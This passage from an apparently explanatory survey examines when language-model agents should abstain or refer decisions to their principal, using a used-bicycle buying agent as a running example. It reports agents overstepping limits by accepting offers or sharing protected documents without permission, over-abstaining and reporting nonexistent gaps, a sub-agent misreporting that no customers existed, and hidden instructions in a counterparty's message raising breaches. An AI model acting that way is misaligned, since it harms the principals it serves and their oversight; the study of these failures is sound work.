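| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 42.0% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 82.6% | 16.0% | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.9% | 16.0% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | 67.5% | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.7% | 23.7% | −0.289 | −0.019 |

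A model that always abstains scores 0, so all five models would have done better by never answering. Under the rule, a model abstains whenever its confidence is below the threshold, which avoids most of these losses. GPT-5 nano's confidence was almost always below the threshold, so its score rounds to 0. When Wang and colleagues also included the low penalties, the rule raised GPT-5 mini's score by less, from 0.252 to 0.320.

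The rule also requires the model's confidence to track its accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, GPT-4.1 mini was 91% confident on average, and its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 84 points. The rule improved its score from −0.853 to −0.169, which is still worse than always abstaining, so a buying agent with such inaccurate confidence should buy nothing.

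The first prompt asked for the model's "best answer", which may have discouraged abstention. A second prompt told the model to abstain if it wasn't confident enough, but the results hardly changed. The first prompt's wording is therefore probably not the main cause.

The paper's claim that models almost never abstain looks too strong for GPT-5 mini on the harder exam. A model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the threshold, so GPT-5 mini would have needed an accuracy of at least 37% to score −0.537 without abstaining. Based on its other figures, its accuracy appears to have been between 10% and 27%, so it probably abstained on at least a sixth of the questions.

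Most of the ten models are now over a year old, and the GPT and Gemini models were all smaller versions. Until someone shows that newer models do better, it is safer to have the model report its confidence and use ordinary code to compare it with the threshold.

### When the prompt offers a way out

Changing the prompt can make models abstain too often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 1,000 logic problems, each with a set of facts and a conclusion to label true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had an answer. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4 nano was affected most. On the harder half of the problems, it chose "Unknown" 69.4% of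 the time, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

The word used for abstaining hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the abstention rate changed by at most 6.2 points. One model's output included the explanation that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues argue that much of this abstention isn't real uncertainty. When they removed the third option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained, about 66% of the answers were right. But a coin toss would get 50%. If a model knew the answer to a share *k* of these problems and guessed the rest, then

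*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.66,

so *k* is 0.32. On this simple account, the models knew about a third of the answers they withheld and were guessing at the others. Their written reasoning gives a similar picture. A separate language model judged that it reached the right label in 40.6% of these cases and a wrong one in 37.4%.

Whether such abstention is a fault depends on how harmful mistakes are. At 66% accuracy, answering is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1.9 times the benefit of a right one. The prompts didn't specify the harm from a wrong answer, so the models couldn't make that calculation.

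The option to abstain had little effect on questions that already had four possible answers, where the models abstained at most 7.4% of the time. In the Gemma 4 family, the larger instruction-trained models abstained less than the smaller ones. In bargaining, "accept or decline" is a two-option question like "true or false", so a developer who adds "refer to the buyer" as a third option may get many more referrals than the agent's uncertainty justifies.

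### Testing the referral option

Abstention therefore has to pass the same invariance tests as acceptance. Suppose the bicycle buyer's agent can now accept, decline or refer, and gives these invented results:

| Offer | Accept | Decline | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$55, delivery included" | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| "$45, plus $10 for delivery" | 30% | 10% | 60% |

The agent rarely declines either offer, so it looks more stable than one that has to choose between accepting and declining. But whether the buyer gets interrupted still depends on the seller's wording. If each interruption costs the buyer more than it saves, the buyer loses money because of the second seller's phrasing, even though the terms are the same.

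An experimenter can vary the seller's wording, the name of the referral option, its place in the list, and whether it appears in the list or only in the system prompt. Ling and colleagues' results suggest that whether the option is listed matters most. In their experiment, the abstention rate depended on whether "Unknown" was offered, but moving it to another place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points, and replacing the labels "True" and "False" with letters made little difference.

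The test also needs a control in which the agent should refer the offer. For the bicycle, the message could leave out the delivery charge. The agent should then refer the offer or ask the seller, and should stop doing so once the message states the charge.

### When the stated preferences don't settle the choice

Principals often rank their priorities in their instructions without saying how much more one matters than another. Suppose the bicycle buyer ranks four extras in this order: delivery tomorrow, new tyres, a lock, a bell. One seller offers delivery tomorrow and a bell, and another offers new tyres and a lock at the same price. With this ranking, the buyer could prefer either package.

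*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested comparisons like this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B. The models were given a person's ranking of 50 items and asked which of two bundles the person preferred. They were almost always right when one bundle was better item by item. But when the ranking left the answer open, they identified it as undetermined in only 0% to 20% of replies, depending on the model and the kind of ranking.

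Nearly all the other replies picked the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. An agent that follows this rule would give up any number of lesser benefits to get the buyer's first choice. Some principals may want that, but the agent should check. The models rarely said they were making an assumption, and giving them credit when they did raised a model's score by at most 17 points.

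Comparing answers across rewordings would probably not catch a model that answers when it should abstain, because it applies the same unsupported rule every time and its answers agree. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS almost never abstained, even when the prompt turned the ranking into a story about someone choosing a meal. Setting the temperature to zero made no difference for the two models that allow it. Letting the models write and run code didn't help either, because they built the rule into their programs.

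In another task, the prompt listed 150 comparisons among 100 items, such as "A is preferred to B", and asked about two items. Sometimes a chain of comparisons linked the two and settled the question, and sometimes no chain existed. Hosseini and colleagues asked the question openly and also as a multiple choice that included "not enough information". These are the shares of correct replies:

| Model | No answer follows: open question | No answer follows: multiple choice | An answer follows: open question | An answer follows: multiple choice |
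|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

Switching to multiple choice made every model answer correctly whenever the information didn't determine an answer, but only Gemini remained reliable when it did. Claude, which had never recognised a gap in the information before the switch, began reporting gaps that weren't there. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS tended to stop looking for a chain of comparisons too early and declare the items incomparable, which happened to be correct when no chain existed. These problems were hard, with chains nine comparisons long, and each percentage comes from about 30 replies.

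In a third kind of task, the models had to match two groups of people so that no pair would want to leave their partners for each other. Under the strict definition used, some sets of preferences had no solution. With 30 people on each side, GPT-OSS returned no matching for 97% of the impossible problems, but also for all of the solvable ones. GPT-5.2 returned none for 97% of the impossible problems and 93% of the solvable ones. A developer who tested only impossible problems would wrongly conclude that both models abstain appropriately.

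Yet the same models abstained too rarely when they picked from a list of finished solutions, in tests covering this definition and two similar ones. No model chose "none of the above" when the list contained a valid solution. When the list contained no valid solution, GPT-5.2, Gemini and GPT-OSS chose "none of the above" in 56% to 61% of cases and Claude in 3%. A model's abstention rate on one task is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

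### When the sources conflict

Bargainers also receive conflicting facts, as when a seller and an old advertisement give different ages for the same bicycle. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person. The prompt offered both values and "Can't be answered" as options. The researchers read the probability of each option from the model and averaged over every order of the tables and answers.

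When the prompt didn't say where the tables came from, nothing favoured either value, so the third option was correct. Eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5 32B gave it more than half, at 59.4%. Naming the sources changed most of these figures little. These models are older than those Ling and colleagues tested, so the two studies can't be compared directly, but offering a third option was not enough to make most of these models abstain.

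The models ranked sources consistently. When they had to choose one of the two values, most models favoured values from governments and newspapers over those from private individuals and social media users, and no model's preferences formed a cycle. Adding the third option made both answers less likely, but there were still no cycles, and 11 of the 13 models kept the same ranking. A model can therefore have consistent preferences about a question even when it lacks the information to answer it.

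Repetition overrode the ranking of sources when a social media user's table appeared twice and the government's table once. All 13 models favoured the repeated table, although the second copy added no information. Schuster and colleagues forced the models to choose, so their test doesn't show whether an option to abstain would have helped. But a seller can easily repeat a claim, so developers should include repetition among the rewordings they test.

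### Training a model to hold back

Training can make abstention better or worse. AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) covers many kinds of unanswerable question, including those missing necessary context. According to Hosseini and colleagues' summary, it found that abstention remains unsolved in frontier models and that training a model to reason can degrade it. Ling and colleagues put the drop after fine-tuning at 24%. Reasoning made choices more consistent in several earlier experiments, but a developer shouldn't assume that a more consistent model is also better at abstaining when it should.

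In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained abstention directly for an assistant that the e-commerce company Shopify provides to merchants. One large model reads each request and passes it to a smaller specialised model, called a sub-agent. A sub-agent that can't do what the merchant wants may still produce something that looks like an answer. For example, one sub-agent couldn't filter customers by age or sex. When asked for male customers between 30 and 50, it searched the merchant's customer tags for those words, and the assistant reported that no such customers existed.

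Xie and colleagues defined four reasons to abstain: an ambiguous request, missing information, an unsupported function, and a request meant for another sub-agent. Four language models labelled past requests, and a request counted as a case for abstaining only if all four models agreed on the reason. They then fine-tuned two sub-agents, both built on Qwen3-32B, on 12,767 requests to answer and 1,086 to return with an explanation.

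Training the model to abstain raised the share of correct responses from 68.5% to 78.9%. Describing the four categories in the prompt, without training, raised it only to 70.5%. Almost all of the gain from training came from the sub-agent that selects groups of customers, where about 24% of requests called for abstention. The other sub-agent, which rarely needed to abstain, stayed at 75%, so the training did not visibly harm its ordinary work.

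Outside experts then reviewed 2,000 real sessions. They judged 93% of the trained sub-agents' abstentions correct, but the sub-agents abstained on only 70% of the requests where they should have. For every 100 such requests, they missed 30 and abstained unnecessarily on about 5 others.

A buying agent could learn in the same way from offers that principals have already judged. The evidence supports this most directly for offers with missing terms, because all four of Xie and colleagues' categories concern what the request contains or what the sub-agent can do. None covers a complete offer that the agent would accept in one wording and decline in another. To train the agent to respond consistently to such offers, a developer would need to give several wordings of each offer the same label.

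### Negotiators that can ask

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) comes closest to testing referral in a negotiation. Seventeen open-weight models bargained for a simulated principal over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The principal set two limits. The agent could accept anything better than the first on its own, could never accept anything worse than the second, and had to ask the principal about offers in between. Asking used up one of its ten turns. A program with fixed rules played the other side.

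Models accepted an offer in the middle range without asking, or shared a protected document without permission, in 2% to 23% of negotiations. The best model, Gemma 4 26B, reached the correct outcome without breaching any duty in 75% of cases. A simple rule-based program did so in 92%, though Liu wrote it knowing how the benchmark generates its scenarios.

Liu tried three remedies on Qwen3.5 9B. A set of instructions from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and the share that were fully successful fell by 7 points. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. The third remedy, ordinary code that blocked any binding step the principal hadn't authorised, removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements. But it couldn't stop the model from revealing the principal's limit in its messages, so the overall success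 rate didn't improve significantly.

The benchmark also tested pressure that changed only the other side's language. False urgency raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 1 percentage point, and an invented company policy raised it by 0. Neither change was significant. Instructions hidden in the other side's message raised it by 16 points. These are averages over all the models, so urgency may have affected some of them.

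Even when an agent asks for approval, it may ask about the wrong amount. In 27% of negotiations, GPT-OSS 20B requested approval for an amount the other side hadn't offered, while no other model did so in more than 7%. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) uses a setup that guards against this. Its agents can accept a deal subject to the user's confirmation, and the software attaches the exact proposal to the request, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

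Liu's benchmark counts deals and breaches, but it can't show whether uncertainty is a good reason to refer a decision. Fixed rules about prices and protected documents determine when the agent must ask, however sure it is, and asking has almost no downside. None of the studies here lets a negotiating agent refer a decision because it is unsure and then measures both the bad deals avoided and the good ones lost.

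### An experiment on uncertain bargainers

The experiment needs offers whose value to the principal the experimenter knows. Liang and Xu judged their agents against a fixed payoff in this way, which let them identify deals that an agent should never have accepted. For used bicycles, the experimenter could define the value of an offer as

$60 − price − $2 for each day of waiting − $10 if the bicycle is worn.

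The agent would get only a description in words, such as "needs it this week and would rather avoid a worn one", because ordinary code could decide every case from the formula. Half the offers should be worth taking, and they should range from obvious bargains to offers within $2 of breaking even.

The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Write each offer in four ways and check that all four state the same terms.
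2. Pick one at random as the seller's message, and record whether the agent accepts or declines when it can't refer.
3. Measure its uncertainty with each signal from the last section: the probability of the answer word, agreement between repeats, stated confidence, and agreement across rewordings and orders.
4. For each signal, refer the most uncertain 10% of offers, then 20%, then 30%, and let the principal decide those correctly.
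5. Add up what the remaining mistakes cost.

The referral rates have to be equal because referring more offers catches more mistakes even if the signal is no better at finding them. Random referral gives the baseline. If the agent is wrong on 200 of 1,000 offers, referring 20% of them at random leaves about 160 mistakes. The experimenter should also let the model choose "refer" itself, and compare the signals at the model's own referral rate. Repeats and rewordings should get the same number of model calls, say eight each.

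How well abstention works depends on how much the mistakes cost as well as how many there are. Suppose a bad purchase costs the buyer $20 and a missed bargain costs $10. If one signal leaves 70 bad purchases and 30 missed bargains, the buyer loses $1,700. If another leaves 40 bad purchases and 60 missed bargains, there are still 100 mistakes, but the buyer loses $1,400.

To test whether referral prevents reversals, the experimenter should also run the other three wordings of every offer that the agent decided alone, because the money lost doesn't measure this. A reversal is an offer that the agent mostly accepts in one wording and mostly declines in another. Repeated runs of a single wording would show how many reversals to expect by chance.

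The experiment also needs many different offers. Suppose one signal leaves mistakes on 12% of offers and another on 9%, where 6% of offers have mistakes only under the first signal and 3% only under the second. The experiment would need about 780 offers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

In a second version, some sellers should withdraw while the agent waits for an answer, to show how many good deals are lost through referral. Real people would also replace the principal who always decides correctly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that approval requests can be too frequent, too technical or too late to matter. If people start approving everything, a signal that works well at a 30% referral rate with a perfect principal may do worse than one at 10%.

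Checking whether the agent gives the same answer across rewordings should do best if wording causes most of its mistakes. If this check leaves as many reversals as repeating the seller's original message eight times, a developer can skip writing and checking the reworded versions.
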